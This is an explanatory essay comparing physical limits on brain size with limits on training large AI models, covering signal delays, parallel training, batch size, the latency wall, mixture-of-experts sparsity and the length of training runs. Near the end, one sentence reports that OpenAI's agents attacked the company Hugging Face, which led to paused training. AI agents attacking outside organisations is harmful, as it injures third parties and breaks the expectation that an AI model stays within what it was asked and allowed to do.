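Measured fibres are about as slow as the model suggests. A signal takes about 14.8 milliseconds to travel along a typical 4-centimetre fibre between two areas on the same side of the brain, according to *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*, but about one millisecond to cross a synapse. Ringo and colleagues (1994) calculated in *Time is of the essence* that an average fibre between the left and right temporal lobes has a delay of over 25 milliseconds each way, five times what Bostrom's ten-millisecond round trip allows.

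Larger brains reduce these delays by using a different mix of axons. *Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling* (2008) found that from shrews to whales, white matter shifts from thin axons without myelin to thick myelinated ones, which are faster and use less energy. But the average width of long axons rises only weakly with brain size, and the rise comes mostly from the thickest 5 percent (*Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*). Signals therefore take longer to travel along most long connections in larger brains.

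Ringo and colleagues proposed that this delay favours local processing in large brains. Ten round trips between the hemispheres, for example, would add half a second to a task. They suggested that the neurons for each detailed, urgent task gather in one hemisphere, and predicted that the hemispheres of elephants and whales would also be highly specialised. The idea remains a conjecture, because the simulation results behind it could be explained another way.

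### Dividing training among chips

Training a large network takes many chips, partly because of memory. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), training often takes 4 to 10 times as much memory as the parameters alone, since the chips also have to store intermediate results and several other numbers for each parameter. At two bytes per parameter, a network of a trillion parameters would need 8 to 20 terabytes, the memory of 28 to 70 Rubins. Time is an even stronger reason, since a single H100 would take about 16,000 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4's training.

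Training updates the parameters many times, using a batch of text each time. Each update is based on the batch's gradient, a list of numbers that measure how the error changes with each parameter. Each update also starts from the values the last one produced, so updates have to run one after another. Engineers can divide the work within an update in four ways, which *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) compares. One of these applies only to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them.

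| Division | What each group of chips handles | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| By data | A copy of the network and part of the batch | The gradient for every parameter, once per update |
| By layer | Some of the layers | Each token's intermediate results, when they reach the next group's layers |
| Within a layer | A slice of every layer | Partial sums, after every one or two matrix multiplications |
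| By expert | Some of the experts | Each token's intermediate results, to the chips that hold its next expert |

When engineers split the training data among copies of a network, each copy receives about two numbers per parameter for every update. With 100 billion parameters and two bytes per number, each copy receives about 400 gigabytes per update. This amount does not depend on batch size, so larger batches need less communication per token.

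Dividing by layer requires much less communication, but chips with later layers have to wait for the earlier ones. To shorten the wait, engineers cut the batch into pieces and send them through one after another. With p groups of chips and m pieces, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for a share of the time equal to

(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m).

Eight groups would be idle 88 percent of the time with one piece, but 18 percent with 32. Better schedules can almost eliminate the idle time if there are about twice as many pieces as groups. But smaller pieces mean smaller multiplications, which use the chips less efficiently.

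Splitting individual layers across chips requires the most frequent communication, so engineers do it only between chips with very fast links. Similarly, the brain has dense connections between neighbouring neurons and sparse ones over long distances.

Large training runs combine several of these methods. The developers of Falcon-180B, a language model from 2023, used 64 copies of the network, divided each into eight groups of layers and cut each layer into eight slices, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. Combining methods reduces communication because each method's traffic grows with the number of parts that method creates, while the number of chips is the product of all three numbers.

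### The critical batch size

A batch is a sample of text, so its gradient is an estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters. When batches are small, the estimate is poor, and doubling the batch size improves it enough to halve the number of updates the network needs to reach the same quality. Beyond what is called the critical batch size, the estimate is already accurate, so adding more text to each batch mostly adds computation and barely speeds up learning.

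Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 that one update reduces the network's error by

ΔL_max / (1 + b_crit/b),

where b is the batch size, b_crit the critical batch size and ΔL_max the improvement that an infinitely large batch would give. At a tenth of the critical size, an update achieves 9 percent of the maximum, and doubling the batch raises this to 17 percent. At the critical size it achieves 50 percent, and doubling the batch raises this only to 67 percent, a third more progress for twice the arithmetic.

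The critical batch size grows as a network improves, because its remaining errors are subtler and detecting them takes more text. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used this idea to estimate that the critical size grows as the sixth root of training computation. By that estimate, a run with a million times more computation could use batches only ten times larger.

### When data movement slows training

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run could be if it had to finish in three months. Testing this directly would take millions of GPUs, so they built a mathematical model of training and a program that searches for the fastest way to divide a given run among chips.

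They simulated clusters of Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 chips in groups of eight, with fast links called NVLink within each group and slower InfiniBand links between groups. They assumed 20 tokens per parameter and a network that gets deeper as it grows. Some assumptions were optimistic, such as that chips never fail and that tokens spread evenly among the experts.

As a network grows, the computation in each update grows more slowly than the computation in the whole training run. With twice as many parameters, training takes four times as much computation and needs four times as many chips. But if the batch size stays the same, each update takes only twice as much computation, so each chip does half as much before it must exchange results.

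Chips process small pieces of work inefficiently. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ FLOP and moves about 3d² numbers in and out of memory, so halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data moved only to a quarter. At 8-bit precision, an H100 needs matrices about 900 numbers wide to keep its arithmetic units busy. The same calculation gives about 1,370 for Rubin, because arithmetic speed grew more than memory bandwidth between the two chips.

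The table shows how large a three-month run can be before utilisation falls below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain. In a dense network, every token uses all the parameters.

| Chip | Dense networks, FLOP | Mixture-of-experts, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 |
| H100 | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |

The H100 does worse than the older A100 because its links and memory improved less than its arithmetic. This also supports Dettmers's claim about moving data. A company can still exceed these thresholds by buying more chips, but each chip then adds less.

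### The latency wall

Latency sets a stricter limit, because buying more equipment does not reduce it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured how long an A100 takes for even a very small matrix multiplication and found a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds. They allowed as much again for messages between chips, which makes 9 microseconds per multiplication. The limit then follows in five steps:

1. An update has to pass through the network's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards. They assume 100 blocks of layers with two multiplications in each direction, or 400 in sequence. At 9 microseconds each, an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips share the work.
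2. The updates also have to run in sequence. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, enough for about 2.2 billion updates.
3. The critical batch size limits how much text each update can usefully process. At 4 million tokens per batch, the whole run can process about 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a network of about 430 trillion parameters.
5. Training a network of N parameters at this ratio takes 120N² FLOP, which comes to about 2 × 10^31.

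In symbols, the largest number of parameters is

N = (t × B) / (80 × L × t_L),

where t is the length of the run, B the batch size, L the number of blocks and t_L the minimum time for one multiplication. A run that also keeps its chips busy has to be about nine times smaller, or roughly 3 × 10^30 FLOP, even if bandwidth is unlimited.

The paper's abstract rounds the two main results to 10^28 FLOP, where utilisation begins to fall, and 10^31, beyond which training is infeasible. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter version for general readers, gives 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^31. Its example has 120 blocks of layers instead of 100, and about 400 trillion parameters. These differences hardly matter, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their estimates of the latency limits could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100.

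Training a conventional network with one parameter for each synapse in a brain would take 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP. This is about 60 times the threshold for efficient training on H100s, but well below the latency wall. On these assumptions, delay would make a network of this size more expensive to train, but not impossible.

### What would move the limits

The latency wall depends on the square of the batch size divided by the number of blocks. If developers could use batches ten times larger in a network of the same depth, the largest possible run would be 100 times larger. Doubling the training time would quadruple the limit, though competition discourages long runs.

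The threshold for efficient training depends even more on how quickly batches can grow. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the best batch size grows roughly as the cube root of computation rather than the sixth root. With that rule, the simulated threshold for H100s rises from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Epoch AI tried a growth rate between the two and got 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

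Wider, shallower networks would help because chips can split the work within a layer but have to process the layers in order. The assumption that networks must get deeper as they grow comes from the models DeepMind trained for its Chinchilla research. DeepMind did not test whether shallower networks would do as well, so the assumption has little evidence behind it.

Faster links help most if bandwidth and latency improve together. The simulated thresholds for dense networks on H100s are:

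| Cluster | Efficient up to, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Ordinary H100 cluster | 2 × 10^28 |
| One tenth of the latency | 1 × 10^29 |
| NVLink speeds between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the last case "perhaps unrealistically" optimistic, and they expect hardware improvements to raise the threshold by at most a factor of 100. Latency has also improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware since 2017, according to Epoch AI.

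Developers could also avoid the wall by training on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, but the network would perform worse for the same amount of computation. Many now do the opposite and train small models for longer, which requires more updates. At 200 tokens per parameter, with the same depth and batch size, the latency wall would fall to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

Money could stop growth before latency does. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

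### Newer research on batch size

Research since 2024 gives some support to faster growth in batch size. *Power Lines* (2025) found that the critical batch size rises as a power of the number of training tokens, D. It also quotes an earlier formula, 22.91 × D^0.47, fitted to a network of 302 million parameters. Epoch AI gives the formula with 17.75 in place of 22.91. For a run of 10 trillion tokens, the two versions give critical batches of about 30 million and 23 million tokens. According to research described in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), the network's size matters much less than the amount of data. But even with either version of the formula, ten times as much data would require 3.4 times as many sequential updates.

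*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during training. In OLMo language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, it started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them later, the researchers trained the smaller model with 43 percent fewer updates and a slightly better result. The levelling off is hard to reconcile with a critical size that keeps growing with data, but the study tracked the critical size within a run, while the formula compares runs of different lengths.

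In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a network on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The results hardly differed, so even the largest batch was below the critical size. The formula in *Power Lines* predicts a critical size of about 1.2 million tokens. Larger batches may have worked because the researchers used a different training method. Epoch AI had suggested that new methods might have this effect. But these experiments are weak evidence about networks thousands of times larger. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) says the cost of experiments has severely limited research on the related question of which batch size gives the best final quality.

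### Training across several sites

Companies that cannot get enough electricity in one place may have to train a network at several sites. The easiest way is to put a full copy of the network at each site and divide the training data among the sites, which then exchange gradients only once per update.

Distance itself would hardly slow the training of a network like Llama 3.1 405B. With batches of 4 million tokens, its 72 days of training would allow about 1.5 seconds per update, and a signal takes only 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. Bandwidth would matter more, because if training were split between two sites, each would have to send 810 gigabytes per update. To finish the exchange within 1.5 seconds, they would need a link of about 540 gigabytes a second.

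The largest run that is efficient on H100s, which Epoch AI puts at around 15 trillion parameters, would need a much faster link. Each site would have to send 30 terabytes per update. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, an update would take about 0.7 seconds, so the link would need to carry more than 40 terabytes a second. Sites can reduce this traffic by training separately for a while before combining results, but the network may then learn less well. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) says that estimates of how well distributed training works are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

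Near the latency wall, even short distances between sites would be a serious problem. A round trip between sites 80 kilometres apart takes 0.8 milliseconds, which would add over a fifth to a 3.6-millisecond update. Splitting a training run across sites to get more electricity would therefore make it harder to finish in time.

### How close the largest runs are

In 2024, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI expected runs to reach the threshold of 2 × 10^28 in around three years. Grok 4's run in 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is 40 times larger than that, and the latency wall is 40,000 times larger. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year after Grok 4's, they would reach the threshold in about 2028 and the latency wall in about 2033.

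OpenAI's Astra may have come somewhat closer. If it trained on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for three months at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, it used about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The three months and the 40 percent are guesses, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

The threshold comes slightly later than the end of scaling that Dettmers forecast, and crossing it would reduce efficiency gradually instead of stopping growth. It may also be higher for future runs. Epoch AI's forecast of a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run by 2030 assumed about seven months of training. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, the longer training would raise the H100 threshold to about 10^29. Racks that link 72 GPUs at high speed should raise it further, although Rubin's need for larger matrices would lower it. If these effects are as large as the model suggests, a company could do the 2030 run with only a moderate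 loss of efficiency.

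## Sparse activation and modularity

Brains and large language models both save resources by using only a small part of their networks at a time. Both also keep most of their communication within closely connected groups. These similarities are weaker evidence about limits on size than they may appear.

### Sparse coding in the cortex

In a sparse code, each sight or sound strongly activates only a small share of the neurons in an area, and different sights or sounds activate different sets. The human cortex has only enough energy to keep about 1 percent of its neurons strongly active at once. A sparse code can still distinguish many things, because each combination of active neurons can stand for something different. Among 100 neurons, there are 100 possible patterns with one active and 161,700 with three active.

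Activating more neurons at once allows more patterns but uses more energy. Lennie's figures can be used to estimate the best balance. If a neuron at rest uses one unit of energy per second, each spike uses three. In a fifth of a second, 100 resting neurons use 20 units. A strongly active neuron fires about 10 times in that period, so each one adds 30 units.

| Active neurons out of 100 | Information, in bits | Energy units | Bits per 100 units |
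|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 50 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 110 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 44.0 | 320 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 96.3 | 1,520 | 6.3 |

Three active neurons out of 100 give the most information per unit of energy, about 2.5 times as much as 50 active neurons. One is too few because the other 99 use energy even while silent. Real neurons are noisy and don't simply switch on or off, so the exact optimum means little, but the calculation shows why a brain would keep most of its neurons quiet.

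### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture-of-experts model replaces most of the layers that work on each token separately with sets of smaller networks, the experts. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, describe a typical design:

1. A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers. A small component called the router multiplies this list by a set of learned weights for each expert, which gives every expert a score between 0 and 1.
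2. The layer selects the experts with the highest scores. Mistral Small 4, a model from the French company Mistral, has 128 experts and selects four for each token.
3. Only the selected experts process the token.
4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its share of the selected experts' total score, then adds the results. If the four scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the outputs count for 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent.

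There are about 10.7 million ways to choose four experts out of 128, so a layer can treat tokens very differently while using 3 percent of its experts for each one. Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

Training can go wrong if the router sends too many tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training and improve, so the router sends them still more tokens, while the others improve little. The overloaded experts also slow down the whole layer. In a batch of 32,000 tokens, each of 128 experts should receive about 1,000. One that receives 3,000 takes about three times as long, and the next layer can't start until it finishes.

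To prevent this, Sarkar and his colleagues at Amazon add a correction to each expert's score when the layer selects experts. After every training step, the correction rises for experts that received too few tokens and falls for those that received too many. Suppose an overused expert scores 0.62 and an underused one 0.60. A correction of −0.03 lowers the first score to 0.59, so the underused expert gets the token. The layer still uses the original 0.60 when it combines the outputs. The researchers also add some randomness to the selection, so that experts that would have narrowly missed out are sometimes selected and trained.

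### The active share in current models

Mistral announced a larger model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. It has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). The active share is therefore

49 / 1,050 ≈ 4.7 percent.

A dense network of the same size, with every parameter active, would need about 21 times as much arithmetic for each token.

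| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 5.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 billion | 49 billion | 4.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,000 billion | 32 billion | 3.2% |

Large 4 has 56 percent more parameters than Large 3 but only 20 percent more active ones. Most of the added parameters therefore did not increase the computation for each token.

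These shares measure something different from the brain's 1 percent, although the numbers look similar. The model's figure counts parameters, including those in the attention layers, which every token uses. The brain's figure counts neurons that fire strongly over a fraction of a second. A silent neuron still does some work by adding up the signals it receives, whereas an expert that the router passes over never receives the token and does no arithmetic.

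### How much computation sparsity saves

A sparse network usually performs better than a dense one with the same number of active parameters, but worse than a dense one with the same number of total parameters. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of sparsity in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and compared how much computation sparse and dense networks needed to reach the same error.

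They then tested their results on two more models, each trained on a trillion tokens. One was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, and the other was a sparse model with 17.5 billion, of which only 0.85 billion were active. The sparse model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the computation, but it had almost three times as many parameters to store.

The saving grows as the active share falls, though each reduction helps less than the last. For a training budget of 10^22 FLOP and experts of about the best size, Tian and colleagues' fitted formula comes to roughly

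saving = (A + 0.016)^−0.65,

where A is the share of experts that are active.

| Active share of experts | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 3.6-fold |
| 6.3% | 5.2-fold |
| 3.1% | 7.2-fold |
| 1.6% | 9.4-fold |
| 0.8% | 11-fold |

Halving the active share from 12.5 percent raises the saving by 46 percent, but halving it from 1.6 percent raises the saving by only 20 percent. The saving at this budget never exceeds about 15-fold, however small the active share becomes.

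The saving grows with training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the formula predicts a saving of about 11-fold for an active share of 3.1 percent. But the main experiments used at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and Grok 4's training used more than a million times as much. The formula is therefore a weak guide to the saving in the largest models.

Tian and colleagues held the number of operations per token constant and found that dividing a layer into more, smaller experts reduced the error at first, then increased it. When the router balanced the load poorly, fewer and larger experts worked better.

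### Where the hardware stops the gain

Sarkar and colleagues also found that, for a fixed amount of arithmetic, the predicted error kept falling as networks became sparser, even at the limit of their data, where 98.5 percent of parameters were inactive. If arithmetic were the only constraint, it would be best to make a network as sparse as possible.

The answer changed when they counted only the computation that a cluster could deliver in the time available:

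usable computation = peak computation × utilisation × share of time spent training.

Chip utilisation depends on the network's design. Chips running a very sparse network spend more of their time sending tokens to experts and starting many small calculations. One example involved four servers of Nvidia B200 chips, available for five days, and a planned training run of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The cluster could not finish the run in time if more than 96 percent of the parameters were inactive.

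Each design then got as many training tokens as the cluster could process in five days. The best design's predicted error was 0.031 lower than the sparsest design's, which means it would on average give the correct next token about 3 percent more probability. That is a modest gain on a small cluster, but test runs with models of up to 250 billion parameters confirmed that the ranking of designs can reverse when they are compared by hardware time instead of the amount of arithmetic.

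Sparsity might also limit how good a network can become. Sarkar and colleagues fitted a formula with a term that rises with sparsity and does not shrink with more parameters or data. At Mistral Large 4's level of sparsity, this term would leave the error about 0.085 higher than in a dense network, even with unlimited size and data. But their data determine only certain combinations of the formula's constants, so the 0.085 figure is unreliable.

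### What sparsity does not save

Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token. At one byte each, the active parameters would fit on a single 80-gigabyte H100, but the chips have to store all 675 billion. According to Mistral, the 8-bit version runs on a whole server of H200 or B200 chips, both of which have more memory than the H100.

Sparsity reduces how much a chip has to read from memory when it serves one user, but this advantage shrinks with batching. Suppose a layer selects four of 128 experts for each token, and different tokens choose independently. The share of experts that a batch of n tokens needs is

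1 − (1 − 4/128)^n.

One token uses 3 percent of the experts, 22 tokens use half of them and 100 tokens use 96 percent. With 100 users, the chips therefore have to read nearly the whole layer at every step, though all the users share these reads. The chips also have to send each token to the chips that hold its experts.

Sparse networks may also need more data. Tian and colleagues calculated how best to divide a fixed amount of training computation between a network's size and its data. At 10^22 FLOP, their formulas imply that a sparse network with an active share of 7.8 percent should train on about 1.8 times as much text as a dense one. If so, sparsity would relax the limit on computation but tighten the limit on data.

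Most of the cortex's energy goes to maintenance, which continues even when its neurons aren't firing. By contrast, an inactive expert in an artificial network does no arithmetic, though it still takes up memory, which costs money and uses some electricity.

### Networks with costly connections

Engineers decide in advance how to divide a mixture-of-experts model. In 2023, Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues at the University of Cambridge showed that a network can also develop modules during training if long connections are penalized. A module here is a group of units with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the network.

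Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) describe the design in a follow-up study, *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*. Each network had 100 units spaced at regular intervals in a virtual box measuring 5 by 5 by 4. Any unit could connect to any other.

The task was a simplified maze. The network received a goal in one of four places for 20 time steps, then nothing for 10 steps, then two possible moves for another 20. It had to choose the move that led closer to the goal, so it needed to remember the goal and combine it with the information about the moves.

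Training minimised not only the network's mistakes but the sum

task error + γ × Σ|W × D × C|.

W is the strength of a connection and D its length. C measures how easily signals can pass between the two units by all possible routes, and γ scales the whole penalty. If C is the same, a connection of length 4 adds four times as much to the sum as an equally strong one of length 1. Training therefore tends to keep a long connection only if it prevents enough mistakes. A comparison group had a penalty on the strength of connections but not on their length.

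The networks with the penalty on length became more modular than the comparison group and developed hubs, units with many connections that pass information between distant parts. Like many neurons in animal brains, single units came to respond to a mixture of features, such as several places in the maze. Sheeran and colleagues found the same increase in modularity in networks that communicated in spikes and learned to recognise spoken digits, so the increase does not depend on the maze task.

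But the comparison networks also became more modular as they trained. A general penalty that favors fewer or weaker connections therefore produces some modularity, even without a penalty for distance.

### Brain-like structure and performance

More recently, in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such restrictions affect how well a network performs. They trained networks of 100 units, each representing a region in the left half of the human brain. The networks had to remember a pattern and pick it out from three later ones, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

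| Type of network | Accuracy | Rounds of training before performance levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 92% | 4,000 |
| Inputs and outputs only through certain regions | 74% | 21,200 |
| The same, with connections shaped by real brain distances | 76% | 11,700 |

Only the third type did better than chance at predicting the brain activity of people doing a similar memory task. When the researchers shuffled the positions of the brain regions but kept nearby regions similar, the networks still predicted the activity, though less well. The brain's real layout therefore mattered, but much of the effect came from the tendency of neighbouring regions to act alike.

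The unrestricted networks learned fastest and performed best, so a brain-like structure gave no advantage over them. Accuracy fell as soon as the researchers restricted the inputs and outputs. Adding the distances did not lower accuracy further, and it sped up learning. The experiment, so far reported only in a preprint, therefore gives no sign that penalizing long connections by itself makes a network less capable.

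Both experiments are hard to apply to large models. A network of 100 units has at most 10,000 connections, and Mistral Large 4 has about 100 million times as many parameters. The penalty on distance also changes what the small networks learn. When a large model is trained, its parameters usually have no position, and distance matters only when engineers assign them to chips. A poor assignment slows the model but leaves its answers essentially the same.

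Achterberg expects brain-like structures mainly in robots, which have to process constantly changing information with a limited energy supply. He contrasts robots with systems on large computing clusters, which specialise in very different tasks. Akarca argues in *AI needs the constraints of the human brain* that evolution balances the energy a brain uses against the benefits it brings, and that modern AI models do not really reflect this balance. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, since developers adopted them to save computation, but the networks did not learn this design themselves.

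### Do separate modules specialise?

Damage to certain regions of the human brain can take away a specific ability, such as producing speech, while leaving others mostly intact. Dividing a language model into parts called "experts" does not guarantee a similar division of labour, such as one expert for law and another for chemistry, although the name suggests it.

Béna and Goodman (2025) tested this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, using two modules of 25 units each. Each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on the digits and on whether both were odd or even, so in principle each module could recognise its own digit and send the other only the information about whether that digit was odd.

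They measured the separation between the modules as

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

where p is the share of possible connections between the modules that exist. Q is 0 when the modules are fully connected and approaches 0.5 when they are almost separate. To find out what each module knew, the researchers trained another network to identify the digits from the module's activity. They also removed one module at a time and measured how much performance fell, much as neurologists learn from brain injuries.

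The modules specialised only weakly even with Q above 0.4, meaning that fewer than about 11 percent of the possible connections existed. Specialisation rose sharply only when the modules were almost completely separate. It was also stronger when the two digits were unrelated and when units or connections were scarce. If both modules received both digits, they divided the work mainly when each was too small to recognise two digits alone.

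These toy networks show that scarcity can cause specialisation, which supports the idea that tight resources helped to shape the brain's regions. They are too simple to show what the experts in a large language model do. Those experts also differ from the modules in the experiment, because they don't exchange signals with each other within a layer and the router can send them different kinds of tokens.

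Load balancing also makes it harder to assign each subject to a single expert. If 40 percent of the training text were computer code, a single code expert would receive far more than its share of tokens, and load balancing would send many of them to other experts. Brain regions do not have to do equal amounts of work. Experts may still specialise in narrower patterns, but each layer has its own set of experts, so one expert is at most a small part of how a model handles a subject.

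### Similar solutions and different limits

Brains and artificial networks could both benefit from sparse activity even if they shared no limit on size. Sparse activity helps any system in which using a part uses resources and most tasks need only a few parts. Spikes use energy and arithmetic takes chip time, so sparse activity in both systems is good evidence that both have to conserve resources. It is much weaker evidence that these demands stop their growth at similar sizes.

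The trend toward greater sparsity with size also has different causes in brains and artificial networks. In Lennie's account, activity is sparser in human cortex than in rat cortex because human spikes use more energy. Mistral's larger models have also become sparser, with the share of active parameters falling from 6.1 percent in Large 3 to 4.7 percent in Large 4. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of sparsity grew with the training budget, which would give developers a reason to make larger networks sparser even if the price of arithmetic stayed the same.

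Sparsity also leaves a network far more room to grow. A new neuron in the cortex needs maintenance energy even if it never fires, but doubling the total parameters of Mistral Large 4 by adding experts would hardly change the arithmetic for each token. Holding the parameters at one byte each would take eight Rubin accelerators instead of four. If Tian and colleagues' formula held at this scale, halving the active share would raise the saving in computation by roughly a third. Whether that justified twice the memory would depend on the price of memory, which can fall.

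## Childhood and the length of training runs

A human child takes almost 20 years to grow up, and adults have to feed it for most of that time. A longer childhood also makes a child more likely to die before having children of its own. If 1 percent of children died each year, 90 percent would reach age 10 but only 82 percent would reach age 20. Growing up slowly also lengthens the time between generations. A population that grows by half in each generation becomes about five times as large in 60 years if generations last 15 years, but only 2.25 times as large if they last 30. Natural selection favours a longer childhood only where the larger brain or better skills that come with it outweigh these disadvantages.

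A network in training likewise uses chips and electricity for months before it brings in any revenue. Runs can also break down. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) mention in *The longest training run* that Meta's engineers could not keep an early language model training on 128 servers for more than a day or two at a time, because so much went wrong. But developers save the parameters regularly, so a breakdown usually loses some work but doesn't end the run. The greater danger is that a rival releases a better model first.

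### The best length for a run

Sevilla and colleagues, who worked with Epoch AI, imagined a developer with a fixed budget who has to finish a model by a fixed date. An early start gives the run more time, but a late start gives it better chips for the same money. If the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at time T performs an amount of computation proportional to

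e^(gS) × (T − S).

Suppose the developer delays the start by one day. The chips become faster by a share g/365, with g measured per year, but the run loses one of its days. A day is a small part of a very long run, so the delay is worthwhile. In a short run it is a large part, so the delay does harm. The gain and the loss are equal when

T − S = 1/g.

Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.281 for chips alone, which means a dollar buys about 32 percent more computing each year. At that rate, the best length for a training run is 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to delay starting a run, and their rate of improvement adds to that of the chips.

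| Improvement each year | g | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips 1.32-fold | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Chips 1.32-fold, algorithms 1.7-fold | 0.822 | 15 months |
| Chips 1.35-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

The 1.7-fold figure comes from image recognition, where the computation needed for a given result fell 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI later adopted the 3-fold figure, with a range of 2-fold to 6-fold, and estimated that the best length for a training run was between 6.1 and 14.2 months.

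A training run moderately shorter or longer than the best length still achieves most of the greatest possible computation. A run that lasts x times the best length achieves x × e^(1−x) of the maximum, which is 82 percent at half the best length and 74 percent at twice the best length. If the best length is 8.6 months, a three-month run that ends on the same date achieves about two thirds of the maximum. A company with other uses for its chips could sensibly choose the shorter run.

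Rising budgets can be another reason to wait. If a developer has to buy every chip before the run starts, budgets that grow as they did before 2022 reduce the best length from 3.6 years to 9.1 months, even without better algorithms. A company that can add chips during the run doesn't have this reason to wait, because it can spend new money as it arrives. But if it has to fix the network's design at the start, it still has a reason to wait for better algorithms. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026 and calculated a best length of 10.2 months with their original growth rates. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, their equation gives about 6.6 months.

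The argument does not apply to a developer who rents a small share of the available chips. Such a developer would do best to wait until just before the deadline and then rent many chips for a short time, although the critical batch size and delays in communication between chips limit how short the run can be.

### Run lengths so far

Training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which studied 38 models that were among the five largest when they came out. If that continued, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Developers would then need to buy chips faster to keep training computation growing at the same rate. Without faster purchases, growth of fourfold a year would slow to about 2.9-fold.

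A separate Epoch AI dataset gives the lengths of individual runs:

| Model | Published | Training time | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days | 3 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 days | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days | 5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 days | 4 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days | 3.5 × 10^26 |

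Most of the growth in run length in this table happened before GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, computation rose about 17-fold while the length of the run hardly changed. If runs had kept getting 1.4 times longer each year after GPT-4, Grok 3's would have taken about 180 days. Six models are a small sample, and the lengths are uncertain. In its 2024 study of power, for example, Epoch AI put Llama 3.1's run at only 72 days. Still, runs seem to have levelled off at about three months, well short of the proposed limit.

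Little is publicly known about the length of training runs in 2026. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An unofficial page, *GPT 6*, estimates that Astra's pre-training lasted from about January to July. A run of that length would be about twice as long as Grok 3's but shorter than 8.6 months. It would also double the earlier estimate of Astra's training computation, which assumed three months, to about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

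Elon Musk, however, has said that xAI could pre-train a model with 10 trillion parameters in two months (Geeky Gadgets' *Inside the Grok 5 Roadmap*). His figure is a company's plan and the previous one is an outsider's estimate, so they are weak evidence about whether runs are getting longer again.

Companies sometimes delay training for reasons unrelated to chips or algorithms. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It kept larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, and restarted one of them on August 28.

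Network size would also grow more slowly than run length. At Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters, extending a run from 90 days to 8.6 months on the same chips would allow a network about 1.7 times as large.

### Testing the argument on past runs

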